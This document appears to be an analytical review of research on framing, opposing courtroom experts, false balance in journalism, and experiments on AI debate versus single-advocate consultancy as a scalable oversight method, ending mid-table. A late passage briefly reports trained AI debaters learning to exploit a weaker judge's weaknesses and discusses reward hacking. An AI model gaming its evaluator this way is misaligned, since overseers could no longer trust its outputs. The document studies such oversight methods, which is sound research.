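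One side rarely goes unopposed in a political campaign, so Sniderman and Theriault gave some people both frames. They did the same in a second experiment on government spending for the poor, where one frame was about helping poor people get ahead and the other was about higher taxes. People who received both frames tended to choose the position that matched their existing principles.

This is different from saying that the frames cancelled out. Suppose half of the public cares most about liberty and half about order. In the table below, the overall figures for the single frames are real, but the rest are invented.

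| Frame | Support among people who put liberty first | Support among people who put order first | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Risk of violence | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Both | 90% | 40% | 65% |

Hearing both frames widens the gap between the two kinds of people to 50 points, from 20 or 30 with one frame, because it helps people work out which consideration they care about more. Overall support doesn't show this effect. It lies halfway between the levels for each frame alone, as it would if the frames had simply cancelled.

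If a question has no correct answer, a closer match between opinions and values may be the best result we can ask for, but it is different from accuracy. Someone who values order could apply that value consistently and still be wrong about whether the rally will turn violent. The two "speakers" were also phrases in a survey question, so neither could dispute the other's claims.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman made the competition less even in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran experiments with students and other adults about the rights of an extremist group and a proposal to manage urban growth. For the growth proposal, they chose strong and weak frames for each side by first asking people how effective various arguments were. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and building community was a weak one. Economic cost was a strong argument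 against it, and doubt about voters' competence to decide the issue was a weak one.

Two strong opposing frames roughly offset each other. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one, and repeating the weak frame made little difference. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

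The finding that the stronger argument wins when both sides get a hearing is close to true by definition, because "strong" here means that people in a pretest found the argument effective. It doesn't show that the better argument wins. Chong and Druckman were careful about this distinction, and warned elsewhere that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or an outright lie. These experiments don't test whether true answers tend to come with strong arguments, which we would need to know for AI debate.

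The timing of the two messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message did not. Opponents who write to our town a week after the fluoride supporter may therefore have an advantage they would lose if the council printed both letters on the same page. A judge who reads a whole AI debate in one sitting is more like a resident who reads both letters together.

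Most political framing experiments use issues that people haven't thought much about, which may exaggerate the effect of a frame. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. Michael Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of frames and party cues on Swiss voters during a heated referendum on immigration. According to *Framing Effects*, the voters reinforced their existing partisan attachments whichever side the frame favoured. Presumably they had already heard both sides, and another argument mostly reminded them of the one they supported.

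### Opposing experts in court

American courts rely on opposing lawyers to protect juries from bad science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability. It also said that the normal remedies for shaky evidence that is admitted are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera asks whether these remedies help jurors reach decisions that reflect the quality of the evidence.

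A second expert might make jurors better at telling sound testimony from flawed testimony, an ability psychologists call sensitivity, or she might make them doubt experts in general. In the invented figures below, half of all testimony is sound, and a juror judges correctly if he accepts sound testimony or rejects flawed testimony.

| What jurors hear | Accept sound testimony | Accept flawed testimony | Accuracy |
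|---|---|---|---|
| First expert only | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Second expert, who causes general doubt | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Second expert, who increases sensitivity | 70% | 40% | 65% |

Both kinds of second expert reduce belief in flawed testimony by 20 points, so an experimenter who tests only flawed testimony will conclude in either case that the second expert has educated the jury. To tell the two kinds apart, the experimenter has to test sound testimony as well.

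General doubt leaves accuracy unchanged in this table only because half of the testimony is sound. If 90% were sound, the same doubt would reduce accuracy from 67% to 51%. If only 10% were sound, it would raise accuracy from 43% to 59%. So an audience that has only become more suspicious can appear to judge better or worse, depending on how much of the testimony in the experiment is sound.

Lora Levett tested both sound and flawed expert testimony in her master's research, which Kovera supervised. Members of the public read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert testified about how suggestible child witnesses are. The quality of the research behind this testimony varied. Some participants read no reply from the prosecution, some read a standard reply from an opposing expert, and some read a reply in which the opposing expert discussed the defence expert's methods.

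The opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony without making them more sensitive to its flaws, even when she explained what was wrong with the other expert's methods. The one sign of sensitivity was that jurors rated the defence expert as less credible if his opponent had pointed out that a study lacked a proper control group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

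General doubt about the experts also hurt the defence more than the prosecution. Jurors who read an opposing expert returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. The defence needed its expert to cast doubt on the child's account. When jurors discounted both experts, they still had that account to consider, and the defence had lost one of its answers to it.

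Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, then asked why the safeguard had failed. Her first study used a sexual harassment trial to examine the role of jurors' attitudes. Her second used research on child suggestibility to examine the role of how the experts' credentials were presented. Her third used a first-degree murder trial to try changes designed to correct for both influences. A conventional opposing expert again produced general scepticism. Levett thought her changes might help but needed more testing.

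Part of the problem may be that jurors treat the disagreement itself as evidence. Suppose that half of all expert testimony is flawed, that flawed testimony draws an opposing expert 90% of the time, and that sound testimony draws one 60% of the time. A juror who can't follow the science but sees that there is an opposing expert should raise the chance that the first expert is wrong from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

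But if a party with enough money can always find someone to disagree, the juror learns nothing from the opposing expert's appearance, and the chance should stay at 50%. Only what she says can help him, and he may not understand it well enough to use it. A judge in an AI debate is in the same position, because the procedure supplies an opponent whether the first debater is right or wrong.

Some later experiments look more encouraging. In one, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which a forensic expert gave invalid testimony about a hair comparison. They returned more not guilty verdicts when a defence expert taught them the limits of that testimony. The trial judge's instructions did not affect the verdicts.

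Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found a similar result with fingerprints in *Battling to a Draw* (2021). They compared a defence expert who explained the general risk of error with experts who had examined the print themselves and reached a different conclusion from the prosecution's expert. All of them made the prosecution's fingerprint evidence less convincing to jurors, but the experts who offered new evidence had the largest effect.

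These results don't contradict Levett's, because in both experiments general doubt would have produced the same pattern as sensitivity to the quality of the evidence. Every juror in the hair experiment considered invalid testimony, so we can't tell whether the opposing expert would have discredited a valid comparison just as much. Mitchell and Garrett measured how much weight jurors gave the fingerprint evidence, but not whether they gave good matches more weight than bad ones.

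The later jurors may really have learned something. The limits of a hair comparison may be easier to explain than the purpose of a control group, and a second examination of the same fingerprint gives jurors a concrete reason to hesitate. If so, opposing experts would help most when the flaw is easy to see once someone points it out. An experiment could test this by varying both the validity of the evidence and the difficulty of the explanation.

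### Answering a science denier

In court, both parties can usually find a qualified expert. Scientists invited to discuss vaccines with someone who rejects the evidence face a different decision. They may make the denier look like a serious opponent if they take part, but they leave him unanswered if they don't.

In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported six experiments on vaccination and climate change, with 1,773 participants in total. In each one, people followed a discussion in which a denier attacked the scientific position. The researchers varied whether and how an advocate for science replied. They measured people's attitudes towards the behaviour that the science supports, such as getting vaccinated, and their intentions to do it.

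The advocate could use two kinds of rebuttal. A topic rebuttal gives the facts. For example, if the denier says vaccines should be completely safe, the advocate describes their safety record. A technique rebuttal exposes the denier's method, in this case by pointing out that he is demanding a standard no medical product could meet. Some participants heard one kind, some both and some neither.

The denier did the most damage when no one answered him. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and the researchers found no evidence that using both worked better than using one, or that rebuttal backfired, even among groups they considered vulnerable, such as American conservatives. These results agree with the finding that refutational messages do better than one-sided ones on public topics, although here the objection came from a real opponent who wanted it to succeed.

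The rebuttals did not repair all of the damage, because after hearing both speakers, people were on average still less favourable to the scientific position than before the discussion. Holding such a discussion can therefore be a mistake even when rebuttal works well.

An invented example shows what this means for the advocate. Suppose that 80 people in an audience of 100 support vaccination. After the denier speaks alone, 70 do. After the denier and a rebuttal, 76 do. The rebuttal has repaired 60% of the damage, but the discussion has cost four supporters. If the discussion will take place anyway, the advocate should take part, because 76 is better than 70. If her refusal would cancel it, she should refuse, because 80 is better than 76. When she isn't sure, she should refuse only if the probability of cancellation, p, satisfies

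80p + 70(1 − p) > 76,

which means a probability above 60%. Schmid and Betsch gave similar advice. They recommended answering deniers in general, but thought that an advocate should consider staying away if this would stop the discussion altogether.

This result depends a lot on the audience's starting point. Most of the invented audience already held the right view, so a discussion could turn more people away from it than toward it. If only 50 of the 100 had supported vaccination at first, the same exchange might have won supporters. Judges in AI debate experiments don't know the answer beforehand, so there is more room for a debate to move them toward the right one.

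The factual questions behind these discussions have correct answers, but the experiments measured attitudes and intentions. We can fairly count a loss of support for vaccination as a move away from the evidence. But only the speaker on the side of the science gave rebuttals, so these experiments, like those on corrections, don't show whether rebuttal also protects a false position. The exchange was also short, and the denier had no chance to reply after the advocate answered him.

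A longer exchange could make technique rebuttals less useful. They are appealing because deniers in different fields use the same few tricks, such as citing fake experts or selecting only convenient studies, so an advocate can prepare for them without mastering every topic. But a denier can also accuse a scientist of selecting convenient studies. An audience that has learned to listen for this accusation but can't check it might doubt both speakers, as Levett's jurors did.

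### Equal time for unequal evidence

Journalists often quote one person from each side, which critics call false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side. This format resembles the discussions that Schmid and Betsch studied, except that the two people usually don't answer each other and the reader sees only what the reporter chose to include.

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 320 participants to read news articles about vaccines and autism or about an unrelated topic. The vaccine articles presented false claims that vaccines cause autism, claims that they don't, or both. People who read articles presenting both were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided.

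The belief about experts statistically accounted for the loss of certainty. As with credibility in advertising, this doesn't show which came first. People may have begun to doubt vaccines and then assumed that experts doubted them too. But it is plausible that the belief about experts caused the loss of certainty, because most readers can't evaluate the studies and have to judge the science by what scientists seem to think.

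This inference rests on an understandable mistake about how the reporter chose her sources. Suppose 95 of 100 experts agree on a question. Two picked at random would disagree only about 10% of the time, compared with about half the time if the experts were evenly split. A disagreement between randomly chosen experts would therefore be quite good evidence that the field is divided. But a reporter who looks for one expert on each side will find them in both cases, so the reader can learn almost nothing about the field from their disagreement.

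The obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) by showing participants how every member of an expert panel had answered various questions. The experts nearly all agreed on some questions and were split on others. Some participants saw only these counts, while others also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

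People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between settled and contested questions when they rated the panel's agreement. The comments should not have affected these ratings, because the counts already showed how far the panel agreed.

Koehler's result is one of the more informative in the literature because the experiment included both settled and unsettled questions. Dixon and Clarke tested only a settled question, on which any increase in doubt looks like a loss of accuracy, while the hair experiment used only invalid testimony, so any increase in doubt looked like a gain. Koehler could compare ratings across the two kinds of question, and found that the opposing comments reduced people's sensitivity to the real level of agreement. In Levett's experiments, opposition had merely failed to increase sensitivity.

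However, Koehler's participants were judging how far experts agreed, not which expert was right. The comments might have helped them understand the arguments while making them worse at judging how far the panel agreed. A debate judge needs to understand the arguments, so the result is a reason to be wary of disagreement as a cue, but it doesn't test debate itself.

Other researchers have had more success with statements about the weight of evidence. In 2015 Clarke, Dixon and colleagues tested vaccine articles that covered both sides but made clear which one the evidence supported. Readers of these articles were less likely to think scientists were divided, and this was associated with greater certainty that vaccines are safe. Megan Imundo and David Rapp tried a similar approach with climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022). Presenting the two sides as equals made people underestimate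 the scientific consensus, and stating the consensus reduced this effect.

These findings can be reconciled with Koehler's because the studies made different comparisons. He compared people who had the counts and the comments with people who had only the counts. The other researchers compared people who read both sides with a statement of the evidence to people who read both sides without one. All of the results make sense if people judge expert agreement best from a count alone, worse from a count with two opposing comments, and worst from the comments alone. A reporter who quotes both sides should therefore say where the evidence lies, but she shouldn't expect this to fully undo the effect of the quotations.

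When the statement comes first, it can work as an inoculation. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported two experiments on climate change in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). In the first, falsely balanced coverage lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. Emphasizing the consensus in advance or explaining the misleading technique could neutralize the harm from misleading messages. For false balance, explaining the technique means explaining why two quoted speakers don't represent equal camps.

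Both remedies depend on someone who already knows the answer, or at least knows what most experts think. The reporter can look up the consensus on vaccines and add it to her article. But the proponents of AI debate most want to answer questions that no human expert can settle. For those questions there is no consensus to report, and the judge has to rely on the two speakers alone.

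## Experiments comparing AI debate with a single AI advocate

Experimenters measure how often judges are right after a debate and after a consultancy. Results in this section are for accuracy unless the text says otherwise.

### Hidden stories

In the 2023 experiment that introduced consultancy, Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. The two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of an average story between them in each round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when people argued. When GPT-4 argued instead, the researchers found no difference between the two procedures.

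Judges decided when to stop. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p after continuing t times scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Another round was therefore worthwhile only if it raised that probability by a factor of about 1.035, for example from 70% to 72.5%. Debates were still shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies.

Wrong verdicts had different causes in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after consultancies with people, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect errors from missed arguments or evidence to become rarer, and errors from obscured evidence to become more common, as advocates become more skilled. This would widen debate's lead. The GPT-4 result fits this view if GPT-4 argued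 less well than the students, but the same result would be expected if debate between AI systems didn't help.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid the text from the judges, and found that judges became more accurate when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. Rahman and colleagues report that human judges in that study reached at best 88% accuracy.

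Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, included tasks in which the debaters had no hidden text. They also measured how well the judge, a weaker AI model, did when it answered directly. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat direct answering on these tasks. In the comparisons below, debate could beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no advice, because consultancy can make judges worse.

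### Judges who already had a view of COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose a topic on which people had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people and selected as judges 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." People can't tell whether a claim like that is true from their general attitude to vaccines, and the two groups were about equally accurate at the start.

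GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, in sessions of three rounds. It could cite web pages that the judges couldn't open. Judges answered before and after each session, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each procedure.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% | 15.2 points |
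| Sceptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% | 10 points |

The advantage was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics (p = .2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefited most, but the table suggests that the two groups differed in their response to consultancy, not debate. Both gained about seven points from debate, while with consultancy mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained five.

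The difference between the 15-point and five-point gains may be due to chance. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ, so the researchers used odds ratios to test directly whether debate's advantage differed between them. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. After consultancy, the mainstream judges' odds were 0.70 times the sceptics'. After debate, they were 1.10 times the sceptics'. The estimated ratio of the second figure to the first was 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. A ratio of 1 would mean that debate's advantage was the same in both groups, and the interval includes it (p = .13). The ten-point average is therefore more trustworthy than the difference between the groups.

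The average has its own weakness, because selection and practice could each have raised the debate judges' accuracy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges weren't much better informed, since they started less than two points ahead, but a diligent judge may still gain more from reading arguments. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

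The advocates for true claims also had an easier job. The researchers gave each side web pages to cite, and found plenty that supported the facts, but often had to search unreliable sites for pages that supported the falsehoods. This imbalance is realistic for COVID-19, but may be less realistic for a question at the edge of human knowledge, where nobody has yet written the pages that support the right answer.

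### Confidence and calibration

A judge's verdict is more useful if her confidence is a good guide to how far we can rely on it. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if her answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores (0.9 − 1)² = .01 if she is right and (0.9 − 0)² = .81 if she is wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores .25.

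Debate improved the judges' score from .272 to .231 (lower is better), while consultancy worsened it from .266 to .335. Giving every answer an even chance of being right would have scored better than the judges did after consultancy and slightly worse than they did after debate. Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

On a true-or-false question, a judge who thinks her answer has a 20% chance of being right should switch to the other answer, so people who reported a confidence of 20 probably meant that they were close to guessing. The Brier score penalizes them heavily when they are right. But both procedures used the same scale, so this is unlikely to explain why the score improved after one and worsened after the other.

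### Judges new to the subject

In an October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues report experiments with 507 judges who had weaker prior beliefs. The topics were ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, then between two more specific statements. After that, the judge read a debate or questioned a consultant. Unlike the COVID-19 judges, each judge in these experiments took part in only one session.

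Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, using at most 100 words per turn. A debater assigned a false statement had to argue consistently with the false general view behind it. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it had only funded research and then given up. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opposing debater, writing at the same time, argued that a country can't ban a service that doesn't exist.

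Accuracy rose significantly among people who judged a debate alone, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), and went from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who questioned a consultant. The consultancy judges still became more confident, going from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while the debate judges went from 58 to 68.

The two groups' initial accuracy differed by ten points, which makes their gains hard to compare. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so answering at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around the final accuracy of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which doesn't rule out guessing.

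The individual answers suggest that the debate judges probably weren't guessing. Judges who tossed a coin would abandon about half of their right answers, but only four of the 38 debate judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who started out wrong corrected themselves. The consultancy judges behaved much more like guessers. Eighteen of the 41 who started out right changed their minds, as did 16 of the 39 who started out wrong.

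As with the two belief groups, a significant gain after debate but not after consultancy doesn't by itself show that debate is better. Carro and colleagues directly test the difference between the two procedures for an AI judge, but not for human judges. We can roughly approximate that test for human judges in three ways from their published figures, if we treat the judges as independent.

| Comparison of 92 debate judges with 80 consultancy judges | Advantage of debate | Standard error |
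|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Gain in accuracy | 18.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Final accuracy if half of each group had started out right | 13.8 points | 6.9 points |

The first comparison doesn't adjust for the debate group's worse start, and the second counts it in debate's favor. The third is fairer because it applies each group's rates of changing right and wrong answers to the same starting point. Debate's advantage in the third comparison is almost exactly twice its standard error, the usual borderline of statistical significance.

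Two other conditions in the same experiment showed smaller gains than the headline result of 16.3 points. In these conditions, 127 and 105 people also read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with others. Their accuracy at that stage rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, respectively. All three groups had done the same thing up to that point, so much of the variation is probably chance.

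Together these 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing. They also started much closer to the consultancy group, and finished 9.9 points ahead of it. The standard error of that difference is still about six points, because there were only 80 consultancy judges. The difference is close to the ten-point advantages in the two earlier experiments, so debate probably helped these judges more than consultancy did, though this experiment alone can't establish that. Pay also differed, averaging £16.93 an hour for the single-judge debates and £11.48 for the consultancies, which may have affected how hard people worked.

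In one of two extensions, Carro and colleagues had 89 judges read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answer a question about another. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. But this accuracy was not significantly better than chance, and the interval around the difference between the two conditions extends about 14 percentage points either way. Complete transfer fits the result best, but a sizeable loss remains possible.

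The other extension combined judges. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority's answer, which was right 62.5% of the time. If a judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = .586, this gives 62.8%, so the improvement is about what vote-counting alone would produce. Letting people discuss the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In the groups made up only of people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence continued to rise.

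### Fewer harmful reversals

The COVID-19 and technology experiments used different topics, judges and AI models, but the judges changed their answers in a similar way. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. For the technology experiment, it covers the 92 people who judged a debate alone.

| Experiment and procedure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
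| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Technology, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Judges didn't correct more mistakes after a debate than after a consultancy in either experiment. Debate's whole advantage was that judges abandoned right answers less often, half as often in one experiment and a quarter as often in the other. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern whether judges had started with low, moderate or strong confidence. Among those with low confidence, 12% abandoned a right answer after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy.

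Debate might protect right answers because a judge who starts out right always hears someone defend her answer, while in a consultancy she may hear only the case against it. It is more surprising that debate and consultancy corrected wrong judges at equal rates, since a judge who starts out wrong hears the right answer defended in every debate but in only about half of consultancies. The debater defending the wrong answer presumably keeps some of these judges from switching. An opponent makes people slower to change their minds, which improves accuracy when consultancy would have talked many of them out of the right answer.

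This advantage depends on how often judges start out right. The rates in the table imply that if all of the COVID-19 judges had started with the wrong answer, almost the same share would have ended up correct after debate as after consultancy. If all had started with the right answer, the share correct would have been about 16 percentage points higher after debate. Debate therefore seems more useful for checking judgments that are already better than chance than for correcting ones that are usually wrong.

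### When the judge is another AI model

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like AI models to do some of the judging. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates about COVID-19, almost exactly as often as the human judges. When the researchers told it to play a person with the background and beliefs of one of those judges, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Every AI judge they tried was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

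Carro and colleagues had mixed results. In the simplest version of their experiment, the AI judges had no assigned beliefs and answered before and after a debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
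| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in Gemma were statistically significant. All three small open models did worse after the debate, and a bias towards the first speaker explains much of this. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. If a judge mostly sides with the first speaker, its accuracy averaged over both orders will be close to 50%, however good the arguments are.

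Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge tested on consultancies as well as debates. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy, a slightly larger drop than after a debate, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). For the other seven models, the experiment shows whether debate improved on the judge's own answer but not whether it beat consultancy.

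Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also gave judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51% on average because debate moved it further towards whichever belief it had been given, which raised its accuracy when the belief was true and lowered it when the belief was false. Consultancy moved Claude away from the given belief in both cases, so its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one.

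These results are hard to interpret as changes of mind. Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to answer from its assigned belief and ignore its general knowledge, but also to revise the belief if the debate contained strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may conflict for a model. If a judge sticks to a false belief, we can't tell whether it is obeying the instruction to answer from that belief or failing to follow the argument.

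Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies with apparently opposite results, partly because the studies compared debate with different baselines. Debate's 19-point lead over consultancy doesn't mean that Qwen did better than it would have alone, and Rahman and colleagues say that debate only sometimes raised its accuracy above that level. The COVID-19 debaters also had sources that the judge lacked, while the technology debaters had only a stronger model's knowledge and skill.

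The wider literature also suggests that debaters need to know something the judge doesn't for debate to help. Carro and colleagues report that experiments with stories hidden from the judge favoured debate, that Kenton's tasks without hidden text showed little benefit, and that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Too large a gap in ability may also be a problem. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, perhaps because such a judge can't follow the argument. Debate could also reduce accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model.

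This would explain why GPT-5.2 gained while the small models lost, but not why GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which began with about the same accuracy as GPT-5.2, didn't improve. It also doesn't explain why people, who presumably knew the least about these technologies, gained the most. But people differ from the small models in other ways too. For example, they may not side with whoever speaks first.

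None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, as proponents of debate ultimately want to do. Carro and colleagues review later work that has begun to try this. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. A 2026 project by Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics by training with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 paper by Kenton's group reported that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing what the developers intended) than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

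### Hearing both sides, or hearing them answer each other

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and the advocates can reply to each other. The experiments described so far in this section changed both things at once, so they can't show which difference helped judges keep their right answers.

Two other designs present arguments for both sides without rebuttals. In double consultancy, a condition used by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge hears two consultants argue for opposite answers. In contrastive explanation, which Chenglei Si and colleagues studied in 2023, a single AI system explains both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Contrastive explanation resembles a non-refutational two-sided message, except that the system isn't trying to persuade anyone of either side.

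Suppose, with invented figures, that judges are right 60% of the time after consultancy, 68% after double consultancy and 70% after debate. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy would then come from hearing the other case, and developers could get that part more simply by asking for two separate essays. If double consultancy instead produced 62%, most of the advantage would come from the debaters' replies to each other. The source of the advantage also matters for the argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because that argument is about the replies.

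In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest tests of debate on hard reading questions. One test gave each side a single turn, so the judge heard both cases but no replies, and another allowed two turns. According to Carro and colleagues, neither improved the judges' accuracy. Debate did improve accuracy in a later experiment by Michael and colleagues, which used questions from the same collection. Their judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they thought worthwhile, but the experiment also had practised debaters and a different way of revealing the text. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

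Rahman and colleagues asked two AI models to identify the advocates' persuasive strategies in each session, and counted a strategy only if both models found it. Debaters presented conflicting evidence for 67% of claims. Consultants did so for 43% to 56%, depending on the judge's beliefs and on whether the consultant was right. Debaters pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies for only 7% to 8% of claims, and consultants for 3% at most.

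These debaters thus seem to have contributed more by bringing evidence for the other side than by exposing bad reasoning. Two consultants who never read each other's arguments could have supplied much of the same evidence. But counting strategies doesn't show which ones changed a judge's mind, and one good objection could matter more than several pieces of evidence.

The evidence is clearer that the order of replies affects who wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared two formats on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with an AI judge. In the simultaneous format, both debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying, which gave the second a significant advantage. The questions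 had no correct answers, so the experiment measured persuasiveness and not accuracy.

The second debater's advantage could come from having one more chance to rebut or from having the last word. Either way, debaters get it by going second, whether or not their answer is right, so it can't raise average accuracy if the experimenters assign positions at random. For this reason, Carro and colleagues used the simultaneous format in their later experiments and showed each debate in both orders.

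In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues also tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe. They recorded each model's view of the questions beforehand, and counted a position as a belief if the model kept to it when they reworded the question. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, in consultancies as well as debates. This could help accuracy if models' beliefs are usually true, but a model with a mistaken belief would have the same advantage, and the judge would have no way of knowing that the belief was mistaken. However, another AI model rated the arguments that went against the debaters' own views as better written, particularly in clarity and relevance, so writing quality was a poor guide to which side would persuade.

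The strategy counts also show that consultancy corresponds only loosely to a one-sided message. Many of the consultants on COVID-19 presented conflicting evidence, which suggests that they engaged with the other answer rather than only listing points for their own. The researchers had let the model and the judge's questions determine whether this happened. To test whether an AI adviser's sidedness affects accuracy, an experimenter would have to control it by telling some consultants to ignore the other answer, others to raise the best objection and rebut it, and others to admit the objection and leave it unanswered.

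Each kind of consultant would also have to defend the right answer half the time, since a rebuttal that helps right and wrong answers equally doesn't change accuracy. Suppose rebutting an objection raises judges' acceptance of right answers from 75% to 80% but leaves their acceptance of wrong ones at 55%, perhaps because rebuttals of true objections tend to sound weaker. Accuracy would then rise from 60% to 62.5%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take roughly 6,000 independent judgments for each kind of consultant, more than ten times the number of consultancy sessions Rahman and colleagues ran.

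## Testing the predictions against the debate results

A persuasive AI adviser improves a judge's accuracy only when it is right. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can estimate how much a single adviser helps or harms. The table shows the share of judges who reached the right answer. We calculated the bottom row and the debate column by combining the published session counts.

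| Judge's first answer | After a right consultant | After a debate | After a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 84.8% | 49.3% |
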